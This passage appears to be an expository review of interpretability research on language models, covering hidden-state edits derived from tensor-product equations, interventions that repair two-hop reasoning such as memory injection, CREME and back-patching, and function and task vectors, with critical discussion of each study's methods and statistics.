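| Replace an element of a list in a program | 99% |
| Change how often a program repeats a list | 100% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Change which list the function receives | 96% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective within a sentence | 98.0% |
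| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

Changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, for example, should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. When a relative clause moves from a plural noun to a singular one, or the reverse, its verb has to change to match. The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%, so some kinds not listed here did worse. McCoy and colleagues take the failures as a sign that networks are only approximately symbolic, but an imperfectly fitted equation would also make some edits fail.

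The sentence about the clever doctor is an illustration without a success rate of its own. The closest measurements come from an experiment on whether such edits change grammatical position or only word order. It compared two edits:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

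Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place. But the first moves it out of a phrase attached to the subject and into the object, while the second moves it out of the object and into a phrase attached to the object. If only word order mattered, the vectors for the two edits would be interchangeable.

McCoy and colleagues tried eight such comparisons, using the passive and present-tense tasks and moving adjectives in both directions. Each edit succeeded 94 to 100% of the time on the kind of sentence they had built it for. On the other kind, most edits succeeded less than 10% of the time, but some involving relative clauses reached 38 to 61%. The edits therefore act on grammatical structure, though in some constructions they seem to depend partly on word order.

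When the edit was restricted to the states of the word itself, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving a word to another role became much less reliable. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly at that word's position and to spread information about structure over many positions. An edit at one position would therefore miss most of the structural information, even if it had the right direction.

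### Comparison with whole-state patching

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, compared edits from an equation of this kind with ordinary activation patching. Their prompts had the form "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". For ordinary patching, they copied one token's entire state from a prompt about a different person, such as an actor. For the equation-based edit, they computed the new state by adding the difference the equation predicts between the two subjects.

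The effects of the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.9998 across all layers and positions in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and the average gap between their scores was at most 0.0014. These edits therefore did not have inflated effects, unlike many directions learned by DAS. But the result covers only one rigid sentence pattern and is not independent confirmation, since McCoy worked on both studies.

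Zhang and McCoy also built linear probes from the equation without training them separately. Each probe reverses W, unbinds the role and compares the result with the known filler vectors. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones. The subject and object probes used the same filler vectors, which suggests that the models represent a noun similarly in both positions.

### Combinations left out of the fit

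A good fit on familiar pairs does not prove that a network combines fillers and roles systematically. If the filler and role vectors have enough entries, W can give every pair an unrelated code, so the equation can act as a lookup table for combinations such as "cats as subject".

McCoy and colleagues showed this with two artificial encoders. One followed the tensor product formula, and the other assigned a random vector to each pair. DISCOVER approximated both well. But when the researchers left certain pairs out of the fit, DISCOVER could predict their codes only for the first encoder.

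They ran the same test on the real networks. In the letter experiments, for example, they fitted the equation on data that never had C in third place, though it had C in other places and other letters in third place. The baseline was the success rate of an equation that places all the familiar pairs correctly and orders the remaining fillers at random. With n unseen pairs, that rate is 1/n!, or one in six for three pairs.

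The equation clearly beat this baseline in every small network except the transformer trained to interleave. It also beat the baseline for the full-stop states of all seven language models, except in the first layer of some models. In GPT-OSS it succeeded on five of the six tasks. With two unseen pairs, for which the baseline is 50%, accuracy was 94% on syllogisms, 100% on code and the three grammar tasks, and 43% on arithmetic. These figures come from the examples used to tune the fit, but the pattern was the same on separate test examples.

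The tuning adjusted a penalty that pushes unneeded entries of the filler and role vectors towards zero, which discourages a separate code for each pair. For the full-stop states of the three language models used for tuning, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86 to 90% with it. The failure on the random encoder shows that the penalty cannot create regularity that a network lacks.

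The evidence for arithmetic is therefore mixed. Edits to numbers nearly always worked, but the equation could not predict how GPT-OSS represents a digit in a position left out of the fit. This may be because there are so few digits to learn a pattern from.

The researchers withheld these combinations only from the equation, so the language models may have seen all of them in training. The test shows that the models' codes are regular, but not that the models can handle new combinations. Earlier studies found that networks often fail at this, for example when a word they have seen only as a subject appears as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give a regular form only to the combinations in the training data.

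### Limits of the method

The experimenter has to supply the roles, which is feasible for short expressions and sentences from a fixed grammar but much harder for ordinary text. In the 2019 study, role learning networks learned the roles automatically, but only for a recurrent network on an artificial task. McCoy and colleagues kept the roles fixed to concentrate on how networks represent structure rather than which structure they represent.

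A good fit also does not show that a network encodes only the proposed structure. Bidirectional roles would perfectly fit a network that counts only from the left, because the equation can work without the position from the right. Finding the network's actual roles would require simplifying the scheme until the accuracy fell. The same applies to the layers of GPT-OSS, which may each hold a different part of what the equation contains. The fit cannot identify the binding method either, because with suitable vectors and W the equation also covers alternatives such as circular convolution.

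DISCOVER describes a network's hidden states but does not explain how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that attention heads or MLPs compute outer products, and they leave open how later layers use these states.

The form of the equation also limits what the edits can do for multistep reasoning. Each number in 7 + −6 × 3 contributes a separate term, and no term depends on two numbers, so the equation has no term for the product −18. GPT-OSS still has to multiply and add when it generates the answer. The edits change which problem the model solves, but they do not supply an intermediate result or correct a faulty step.

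## Moving hidden states between layers to repair two-hop answers

Since 2023, researchers have tried to correct wrong answers to two-hop questions by intervening in the forward pass. Some supply the missing intermediate result, and others move hidden states between layers so that more layers remain for the second step.

### How large the compositionality gap is

A model may correctly identify John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse, but fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Khandelwal and Pavlick (ICML 2026) measured this compositionality gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong when it gets both single steps right. If a model gets both steps right for 50 questions but answers only 30 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 40%.

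| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

The figures come from 100 examples of each of four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. Increasing model size helped less and less, and the instruction-tuned Llama with 405 billion parameters did no better than the one with 70 billion. R1 and o4-mini could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before they answered, so their smaller gaps don't show that they combine facts better within one forward pass.

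The prompts gave ten examples, such as a song title followed by a year, without stating the question, so the model had to work out that the year was the artist's year of birth. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction, the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters came much closer to closing it. Part of the original gap therefore probably arose because the models failed to recognise the task.

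The gap between answering a question's parts and answering the whole question is larger when there are more than two steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions with two to four steps by whether a model could answer the whole question and its parts. Their counts imply a gap of 41% for two steps and 59% for three or four in Llama 3 (8B). In GPT-J (6B), an older model, the gap is 56% for two steps, 73% for three and 81% for four.

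Newer models do better in a single pass, though far from perfectly. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions they had to answer without writing any reasoning, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, now an older model, correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Anthropic's Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

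Success also depends on how the model learned the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 (8B), GPT-4o and other models on invented facts, which rules out memorised answers. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their ordinary training.

### Answers with and without a visible middle step

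Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to find out what happens between question and answer. This method multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, and ranks every token in the vocabulary by the resulting scores. If "Lennon" ranks near the top halfway through the layers, the state probably encodes the performer.

They scored each intermediate word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth, and kept its best score across the layers. In 82% of the examples that Llama 3 (3B) answered correctly, the intermediate word either reached first or second place in some layer or never entered the top ten. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first case compositional processing and the second direct processing. The model mostly uses compositional processing for the Spanish antonyms described earlier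 and direct processing for the birth years of film directors.

Across tasks, the presence of a visible middle step was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). In some tasks, the intermediate word was clearly visible even when the final answer was wrong.

The logit lens only reads a state, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also patched states between runs. While the model was translating the opposite of one English word into Spanish, they gave it a state from a run in which it was translating the opposite of another into German. Where the middle step had been visible, the original answer largely disappeared and the Spanish word for the second opposite became more prominent, which suggests that the model uses the middle step. But the German word for that opposite rose by about as much, so the state evidently also carried either the German answer or, like a function vector, the task of translating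 into German.

Whether a model goes through a middle step or straight to the answer seems to depend on how it represents the input and the answer. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector that, added to the embedding of the input, leads to the unembedding vector of the answer. The better this vector worked on new examples, the less often a middle step appeared. How well it worked accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65), and four other models gave similar results. However, the correlation rests on only 12 tasks, and it fell to 0.30 when they read the states by a different method.

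This matters for repairs because most of them assume that the hidden state contains a representation of John Lennon that can be moved or strengthened. If the model goes straight from the song to the spouse, such a repair has no clear target. The representation may still be present in a form that the logit lens cannot read, since the lens only finds information stored along the directions the model uses for its output. But a researcher who can't detect the representation doesn't know which state to edit.

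### Adding John Lennon from outside

The early repairs date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers tested them on models that are now old. The differences between the repairs are easiest to see on the question about "Imagine".

The simplest one gives the model the missing name. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, split the name into tokens, added up the unembedding vectors of those tokens, and added the sum to the output of the attention heads in one layer:

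a′ = a + τ(u_John + u_Lennon)

Here a is the attention output and τ sets the strength. The logit lens would decode the added vector as "John" and "Lennon". If later layers can use this vector as they use their own intermediate results, they should retrieve Yoko Ono, and the injection would be a compositional operator.

In an example from Sakarvadia and colleagues, GPT-2 Small had to name the country with the largest coral reef system off its coast. Injecting "The Great Barrier Reef" at layer 9 raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. Across two sets of questions and two sizes of GPT-2, the largest average increase was 424%.

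Such percentages can describe very small changes. On the larger question set, GPT-2 Small initially gave the right answer an average probability of 0.086%, and five times that is below 0.5%. Sakarvadia and colleagues chose the best layer and strength using the same questions on which they reported results, and left outliers out of the averages.

The control injections used common words, such as frequent nouns and verbs. These usually lowered the probability of the right answer, and none did as well as the chosen names, so the content of the injection matters. But this control doesn't rule out that injecting "John Lennon" makes "Yoko Ono" more likely by simple association, without the model applying "spouse of" to him. A better control would inject the same name into a question about Lennon's birthplace and check whether "Yoko Ono" still becomes more likely.

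### Rerouting the first answer into the second question

Patchscopes is a family of methods that copy a hidden state into a different prompt and let the model continue. Researchers can use them to read a state. They write a prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, then replace the placeholder's hidden state with the one under study. If the model then describes an English singer called John Lennon, the state encoded him. Unlike the logit lens, this method can recover a name before it is in a form suitable for output.

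The developers also used Patchscopes for repairs:

1. Split the question into "the performer of Imagine" and "The spouse of".
2. Run the first part and record the hidden state of its last token at some layer.
3. Run the second part and put the recorded state in place of its last token's state at some layer.
4. Let the model finish.

If the recorded state encodes Lennon, the model should continue roughly as if it had read "The spouse of John Lennon". This doesn't require supplying his name, but it does require knowing where to split the question.

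The test used Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters. The developers generated 1,104 two-step questions but evaluated only the 46 for which the model could answer each step separately. With the repair, the model answered 50% of them correctly, compared with 19.6% normally and 35.7% with chain of thought.

This result is weaker than it looks because a question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer, and a model with 40 layers has 1,600 combinations. Chain of thought got one attempt per question, with only 20 tokens to reason and answer. Its 35.7% score doesn't match a whole number of correct answers out of 46, so it was probably calculated from a different number of questions. The developers described the repair as a proof of concept, not a competitor to chain of thought.

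### Editing the attention module that fails

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, first examined the errors models make. Among 200 two-step examples, the most common error, at 36%, was stopping at the first answer. For example, a model might answer "Lennon" when asked for Lennon's spouse. Another 12% were shortcuts, as when LLaMA-2 (7B) was asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia and answered Italy, which fits the player but not the sport.

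To test whether the model uses the intermediate result, they then removed its words from the hidden state as read by the logit lens. Removing them around layers 15 to 20 made the correct final answer less likely, while removing random words had almost no effect.

Their repair, CREME, changes the weights of one attention module. Applied to the "Imagine" question, it works as follows:

1. Run both "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is".
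2. Copy the output of one attention or MLP module at a time from the second run into the first, and see which copy does most to raise the probability of "Yoko Ono". Averaged over many questions, this was attention at the last token in layers 18 and 19.
3. Change that module's output matrix so that the original question now produces the output that the question about Lennon produced.

Call the matrix M, its input in the first run k, and its output in the second run v. The edited matrix is

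M′ = M + (v − Mk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying M′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, computed from Wikipedia text, reflects which inputs are common, and C⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions that are rare in ordinary inputs. This is meant to keep the model's answers to other questions the same.

Li and colleagues compared CREME with the two earlier repairs. They counted how often the correct answer became more probable than the wrong answer that the model had originally given:

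| | LLaMA-2, edited question | LLaMA-2, reworded | OpenAlpaca, edited question | OpenAlpaca, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59.5% | 35.7% | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Patchscopes | 53.0% | – | 57.3% | – |
| Memory injection | 63.0% | 40.3% | 58.7% | 43.8% |
| CREME | 87.5% | 52.9% | 95.3% | 70.5% |

The measure is lenient, since the unrepaired models passed more than half the time even though the questions came from their failures. Still, CREME was clearly ahead, and the Patchscopes repair did not help. As a side effect, memory injection in LLaMA-2 raised the probability of the same answer to unrelated questions by an average of 2,672%, compared with 86% for CREME. Tiny starting values inflate both numbers, but the difference supports the suspicion that injection works partly by association.

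On average, CREME more than doubled the probability of the right answer to questions that shared only the first step with the question used for the edit, though from a low base. In one example, Li and colleagues edited LLaMA-2 with a question about the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. The edit changed the model's answer from France to the United States, which is right because the creator was Edgar Allan Poe. It also corrected the model's answer about the city where the creator died, from Paris to Baltimore. An edit that only promoted "United States" would not obviously change the second answer this way.

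CREME needs only one pair of questions for each edit. But the second question names the intermediate result, so whoever makes the repair must already know that result.

### Giving the model the same layers twice

Back-patching needs neither the name nor a split question. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, based it on a diagnosis that the title summarises. If the model identifies Lennon only in a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse, even though earlier layers do. The remedy is to send the late state back:

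1. Run "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and record the hidden state of one token at a later layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the same question again and put the recorded state in place of that token's state at an earlier layer, say layer 8.
3. Continue the forward pass as usual. Layers 9 to 20 now process a state that has already been through them once.

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to check whether the intermediate result appears later in the hidden states when a model answers wrongly. They first removed questions that the model could answer by a shortcut, such as those where it still said Yoko Ono when asked for "the spouse of Imagine". In Llama 3 (8B), which has 32 layers, the intermediate result first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. This fits the diagnosis, but the results for the other models fit less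 well. In three of them the delay was between 0.2 and 2.1 layers, and in LLaMA 2 (13B) and Pythia (6.9B) the intermediate result appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

They then applied back-patching to questions where the model knew both facts but gave the wrong answer. They patched either the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") or the last token of the whole question ("is"):

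| Model | Solved by patching "Imagine" | Solved by patching "is" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia (12B) | 63.2% | 61.8% |

A question counted as solved if any pair of layers produced the right answer. Finding that pair requires knowing the answer, so these numbers are not accuracies. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source is later than the target. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, about 39% of questions would count as solved. The pairs are not independent, so this figure only roughly illustrates the possible effect of chance, but the study has no control that disturbs the states equally often in some other way. The finding that all the previously correct answers stayed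 correct has the same weakness, since each question needed only one pair that preserved its answer.

The layers involved in the successful patches are better evidence. For the last token of the question, most successful patches moved the state from an upper layer to a lower one, as one would expect if the state benefits from a second pass. Biran and colleagues presented back-patching as a method of analysis. They noted that it would become practical only if one could choose the layers in advance, and that chain of thought would be far more effective for getting correct answers.

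### Auto-Patch

Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Patching*, tried to choose patches in advance. They always copied hidden states from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 (7B) and trained a classifier to decide which tokens to patch.

The classifier's training data came from 24,912 trials, each of which patched a single token in one of 1,024 two-step questions from the MuSiQue benchmark. The patched model answered correctly in 23% of the trials. The classifier takes one hidden state from layer 15, a list of 4,096 numbers, and predicts whether patching it would lead to the right answer. On a new question, the model runs once, the classifier marks which tokens to patch, and the model runs again with the hidden states of all the marked tokens replaced.

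| Method | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 without patching | 18.45% |
| Auto-Patch (average of three runs) | 23.63% |
| Chain of thought | 27.44% |

Auto-Patch closed a little over half the gap to chain of thought without trying hundreds of layer pairs and keeping the best. This makes its five-point gain more meaningful than the 32 to 66% for back-patching. However, Jan and colleagues seem to have measured the final scores on the same questions that supplied the training data.

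It is also doubtful that the classifier learned where to patch. Its accuracy on single trials was 81%, but always predicting failure would have scored 76%. In use, it marked all but one or two tokens per question for patching, and the exceptions were mostly the start-of-text marker, unknown symbols and full stops. In effect, Auto-Patch runs almost the whole question through layers 9 to 15 twice. Patching every token except the first might work as well, but the study gives no score for that. It mentions a comparison with random choices but gives no number.

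Jan and colleagues also tried giving the classifier each token's position in the question, which made no difference. In smaller trials on 128 questions, they varied the layers. With the source and target five layers apart, accuracy was low for early layers, peaked when the source was layer 10 to 12, and then fell. Increasing the distance raised accuracy at first and then slightly lowered it. Accuracy evidently depends on which layers are used, and the classifier doesn't choose them.

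### Was the first answer really too late?

All of this assumes that models work through a question in order, first finding Lennon and then his spouse. Liu and colleagues dispute that this holds in general. They read hidden states with Patchscopes, as Biran and colleagues had done, but on questions with up to four steps. They recorded the first layer at which each intermediate result and the final answer became readable. These are the averages for questions that Llama 3 (8B) answered correctly:

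| Steps | First intermediate result, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last token | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 | 37.2% |
| Three | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 | 46.0% |
| Four | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 | 69.8% |

In four-step questions, the final answer is readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate result, which should be impossible if the model needs that result to find the answer. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. In two-step questions, the intermediate result is on average readable first, as expected, so their main finding doesn't directly contradict Biran and colleagues. But the order was still reversed in more than a third of the two-step questions where both results were readable.

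The evidence is limited, partly because states from early layers often produce more or less random text, which may name a common country or city by chance. After Liu and colleagues filtered out continuations unrelated to the question, the final answer's average lead on four-step questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with another. In GPT-J, the final answer did not come before the first intermediate result on average for any number of steps.

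In their alternative account, early layers recall many facts that the context makes likely, and attention in later layers picks out the relevant one. Some of this recall goes step by step, from the song to Lennon to Ono. Some of it is direct, because "spouse" and "Imagine" together already suggest Yoko Ono. The probability of the right answer is then a sum over routes:

P(answer) = Σ P(route) · P(answer | route)

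On this view, studies that find an orderly sequence have found the most probable of multiple routes. This fits well with Khandelwal and Pavlick's two kinds of processing, except that both kinds can contribute to the same answer.

Liu and colleagues looked for causal evidence by inserting corrupted states into otherwise normal runs. In GPT-J, corrupting the last few tokens in early layers did more harm than corrupting the subject of the question, which suggests that the early direct recall there affects the answer. In Llama 3, corrupting those tokens did much less harm than corrupting the subject. Early recall therefore mattered least in Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion, so an answer that is readable early may have little to do with how the model reaches it.

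Their account also offers a different explanation of back-patching. A state from a late layer already contains some information about the final answer, so putting it into an early layer may strengthen the direct recall of Yoko Ono, whether or not the model had identified Lennon too late. Liu and colleagues do not test this, but one could do so by changing the recorded state to encode a different performer before patching it back. The answer should then change to that performer's spouse if the repair works through the intermediate result, and remain Yoko Ono if it works through direct recall.

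Other studies support the step-by-step account in particular settings. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to a model answering two-step questions and found a clear transition at layer 5. The intermediate result was prominent at the position of the first relation by that layer, and the final answer rose at the position of the second relation only afterwards. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) support a modified version of the account in *Back Attention*. They gave LLaMA 2 (7B) questions of the form "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and compared three candidate answers. The model ranked the correct answer (here, Leopold) first in 52.3% of cases, the mother in 42.4%, and Mozart's own spouse in 5.3%.

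According to their analysis, in failed cases the model retrieves the information about the mother only around layer 28 of 32. The last layers still make "Leopold" more likely, so the model can access the second fact. But the same information makes "Maria", the intermediate result, even more likely, and the model outputs "Maria" instead. A repair therefore has to address the late retrieval and also keep the intermediate result from becoming the answer.

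### Second passes built into the model

Yu and colleagues later built the idea behind back-patching into the model itself. They added a trained component, back attention, that lets lower layers read the higher-layer states of other positions. Training determines what the lower layers read, so no one has to choose a token or a pair of layers for each question. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer with back attention matched an ordinary two-layer one. Adding back attention to four existing language models improved their accuracy on five reasoning datasets.

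Looped transformers run the same layers several times by design. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies two-step questions in Ouro, a family of such models. In one of its tests, it moves the query vector that an attention head forms in a later loop into an earlier one, to see whether this corrects a wrong answer.

A second loop is not enough, however. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested models on two-step questions whose intermediate result had never appeared in a two-step training example. An ordinary transformer and two looped designs answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built Baton, a family of looped models that pass the intermediate result to the second loop as a token embedding, as if the model had output "John Lennon" and then taken it as input. When they trained these models to predict only the answers, two of the three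 versions answered almost all of the new questions correctly.

But language models normally learn to predict every token of a text, and under this training Baton's accuracy on the new questions rose and then declined. Zhang and Chen traced part of the problem to two components of the training signal that depend on the particular training set. Removing them raised the peak accuracy but did not stop the decline. The failure arose in the second step, while the model could still recall both facts.

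## Function vectors: adding an operation to a hidden state

Adding a function vector to the hidden states of a prompt that contains only a word makes the model perform an operation on that word, such as translating it, finding its opposite or putting it in the past tense. Most repairs for two-hop questions instead supply a missing intermediate result, such as John Lennon, or give the model more layers in which to use it.

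In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson called such vectors task vectors in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, and Todd and colleagues called them function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Both groups started from in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, a model continues "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" with "light", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The model has to work out the task from the examples, so a hidden state near the end of the prompt might hold the task in a form that works without them.

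### From examples to a vector

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, give the recipe for a task vector:

1. Write a prompt with several example pairs and a final query. Pick this query at random, so that the vector does not depend on the word the model will later have to process.
2. Run the model and record the hidden state at the last token before the answer (here, the last arrow) in a middle layer.
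3. Run a new prompt without examples, such as "big →".
4. Replace the state of its arrow in the same layer with the recorded one, and let the model finish.

If the vector works, the model answers "small" when given "big". The procedure patches a whole hidden state from one prompt into another. The inserted state contains nothing about "big", but later layers can still retrieve that word from its own position through attention.

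A function vector comes from attention heads instead of a whole state. To find the right heads, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then restored the average output that one head produces on intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector v is the sum of the average outputs āⱼ of the best heads on the task in question:

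v = Σⱼ āⱼ

Researchers add it to the existing state, as they would a steering vector, instead of replacing the state.

These vectors can provide most of the benefit of examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-13B, a model from 2023, on five groups of tasks. The model averaged 10% accuracy without examples, 72% with a task vector, and 82% with an ordinary prompt containing four examples.

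The vector for opposites selects an operation that the model can already perform. It does not contain a list of opposites, so the model's later layers still have to find the opposite of "big". A vector for translation into Welsh would presumably not help a model that has not learned Welsh.

### Adding two functions is not composing them

Adding a vector for f and a vector for g to a hidden state doesn't specify which function to apply first, because v_f + v_g is the same vector as v_g + v_f. The order can change the result. If f adds 1 to a number and g doubles it, then g(f(3)) is 8 and f(g(3)) is 7. If a model reliably outputs 8 for the input 3 when this sum is added to its hidden state, something else in its computation must have determined the order.

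Composition also requires the result of f to become the input of g. Adding both vectors to one hidden state sends them to the later layers together and does not force the model to complete f before starting g. A correct answer alone does not prove that the model completed f first, since models often answer two-hop questions without any visible intermediate result.

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) tested the sum of two function vectors on a small puzzle. The prompt gives two paths, B-O-Q-D-A and C-W-V, and two lists of rewards: A has 65 and Y has 75 in the first, and V has 15 and Y has 45 in the second. The model should name the endpoint with the highest reward, which is A, because Y is not on either path. They took one vector from examples of naming a path's last letter and the other from examples of choosing the letter with the higher reward.

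With no examples in the prompt, either vector alone made Llama-3-8B more likely to give the right answer. With the sum of the two, the model was almost as likely to answer correctly as it was with examples of the full puzzle. The sum also worked in some of the other models tested, which were Phi-4, its reasoning version and several Qwen models, but failed in others.

The success in Llama looks like composition, with the model first finding the endpoints and then comparing their rewards, but adding two independent scores would also solve the puzzle. If each letter gets its reward in points, plus 50 points for ending a path, A scores 115, V scores 65 and Y scores at most 75. A has the highest score, although neither rule depends on the other's result. Two vectors that each promote some of the letters could produce the same outcome. To distinguish these explanations, one could look for the endpoints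 in the hidden states, replace one with another letter, and check whether the model then compares that letter's reward.

### A task vector as one blended example

To explain what a single task vector can and can't do, Dong and colleagues propose that it acts like one example in the prompt, formed by blending all the examples it came from.

They derived this from a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. Each example is a pair of vectors xᵢ and yᵢ with yᵢ = Wxᵢ, where the matrix W is the unknown task. The model then has to predict the answer to a new query x. The best single attention layer predicts, up to a constant factor,

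ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The layer compares the query with each example's input and copies that example's output in proportion to the match. This is equivalent to estimating W as Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ. Each term has rank one, so its outputs all lie along a single line, but the sum over several different examples can produce outputs in many directions.

The task vector merges the examples into one pair, x̄ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σ βᵢyᵢ, where the weights βᵢ come from training. In a prompt with no other examples, the prediction becomes

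ŷ = ȳ(x̄·x)

Whatever the query, the output is now a multiple of ȳ.

Blending the examples loses information, as in the task of changing a letter's case. Let (1, 0) stand for "a" and (0, 1) for "A", so the two examples are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). Used separately, the examples give the right answer to both queries. Blended with equal weights, they give x̄ = ȳ = (1, 1), and the prediction for either query is (1, 1), an even mixture of "a" and "A".

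No choice of weights can solve this problem. Suppose a rank-one matrix W swaps two non-zero vectors, so that Wx = y and Wy = x.

1. All outputs of W lie on one line, so x and y do too, and y = cx for some number c.
2. Therefore x = Wy = W(cx) = cWx = cy = c²x.
3. Hence c² = 1, and y is either x or −x.

The vectors don't need to have equal lengths at the start. A rank-one map can swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites.

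Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B by mixing a task with its inverse. In the two-way version of the uppercase task, for example, the model has to turn "a" into "A" but "B" into "b". These are some of the accuracies, in percent, for prompts and vectors based on ten examples:

| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, other direction | Vector, two-way | Examples, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
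| Lowercase and uppercase | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| "Go" and "going" | 95 | 97 | 41 | 80 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| English and Italian | 78 | 74 | 47 | 70 |
| Present and past tense | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |

The vectors scored between 33% and 55% on all eight two-way tasks of this kind. A model that identifies the right pair but picks the direction at random would score about 50%. In the uppercase task, the model produced the right letter but in the wrong case. The vectors did well on two other tasks, as the theory predicts: copying a letter (98%), where x = y, and finding antonyms (73%), if we think of an antonym as −x.

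Letter case provides the clearest evidence, because the examples themselves produced perfect accuracy. In the past-tense task, even ten examples gave Llama-7B only 52% accuracy, so the vector failed there partly because the task was hard for the model.

However, the rank-one map can't describe Llama literally. It sends every query to the same line, so it couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" if those capitals have different directions, yet the vector did this with 91% accuracy. Copying all the letters would also require more than one direction. Llama's non-linear layers evidently add something the simplified model lacks. The theory correctly predicted which tasks would fail, but the same argument would rule out many tasks that succeed.

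A task vector that blends many examples can be worth considerably more than one example in the prompt. On linguistic tasks such as forming plurals, Llama-13B scored 85% with a task vector and no examples in the prompt, compared with 56% with one real example. On knowledge questions the two were about equal, at 69% and 70%.

If one blended example is too little for a two-way task, several different ones should help. Dong and colleagues put a separate task vector at every arrow of a prompt with four examples. Accuracy on two-way tasks improved slightly, as predicted, from 67% with the examples alone to 70% with a vector at the last arrow and 73% with vectors at all the arrows.

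*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* proposes a related account of in-context learning, in which models create subspaces where evidence from the prompt accumulates, and can then solve tasks with simple algebra in those subspaces. The two-way tasks suggest that this algebra can't always consist of adding one fixed vector, because the same vector would have to move "a" towards "A" and "A" towards "a", which are opposite shifts.

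### The task is usable at only a few tokens

Li and colleagues studied where in a prompt such vectors form, using three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompts put "Q:" before each query and "A:" before each answer. The state at the colon just before the answer could transfer the task to a prompt without examples. States at other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" or the line break before the "A", almost never could, even when taken from the same layer and inserted at the matching token.

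Yet a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from almost any of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary may explain some of this accuracy, but accuracy stayed high for tasks that shared their vocabulary. The model therefore carries information about the task throughout the prompt, but that information takes a form that can drive another forward pass only immediately before the answer. A researcher who used the classifier to decide where to patch would choose many tokens at which patching has no effect.

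The vector's accuracy rose with the number of examples, at roughly the same rate as the ordinary prompt's. The two exceptions were tasks that involved counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. The models got much better at counting with more examples, but a vector from a prompt with 32 examples recovered less than half of their accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single hidden state may not be able to trigger.

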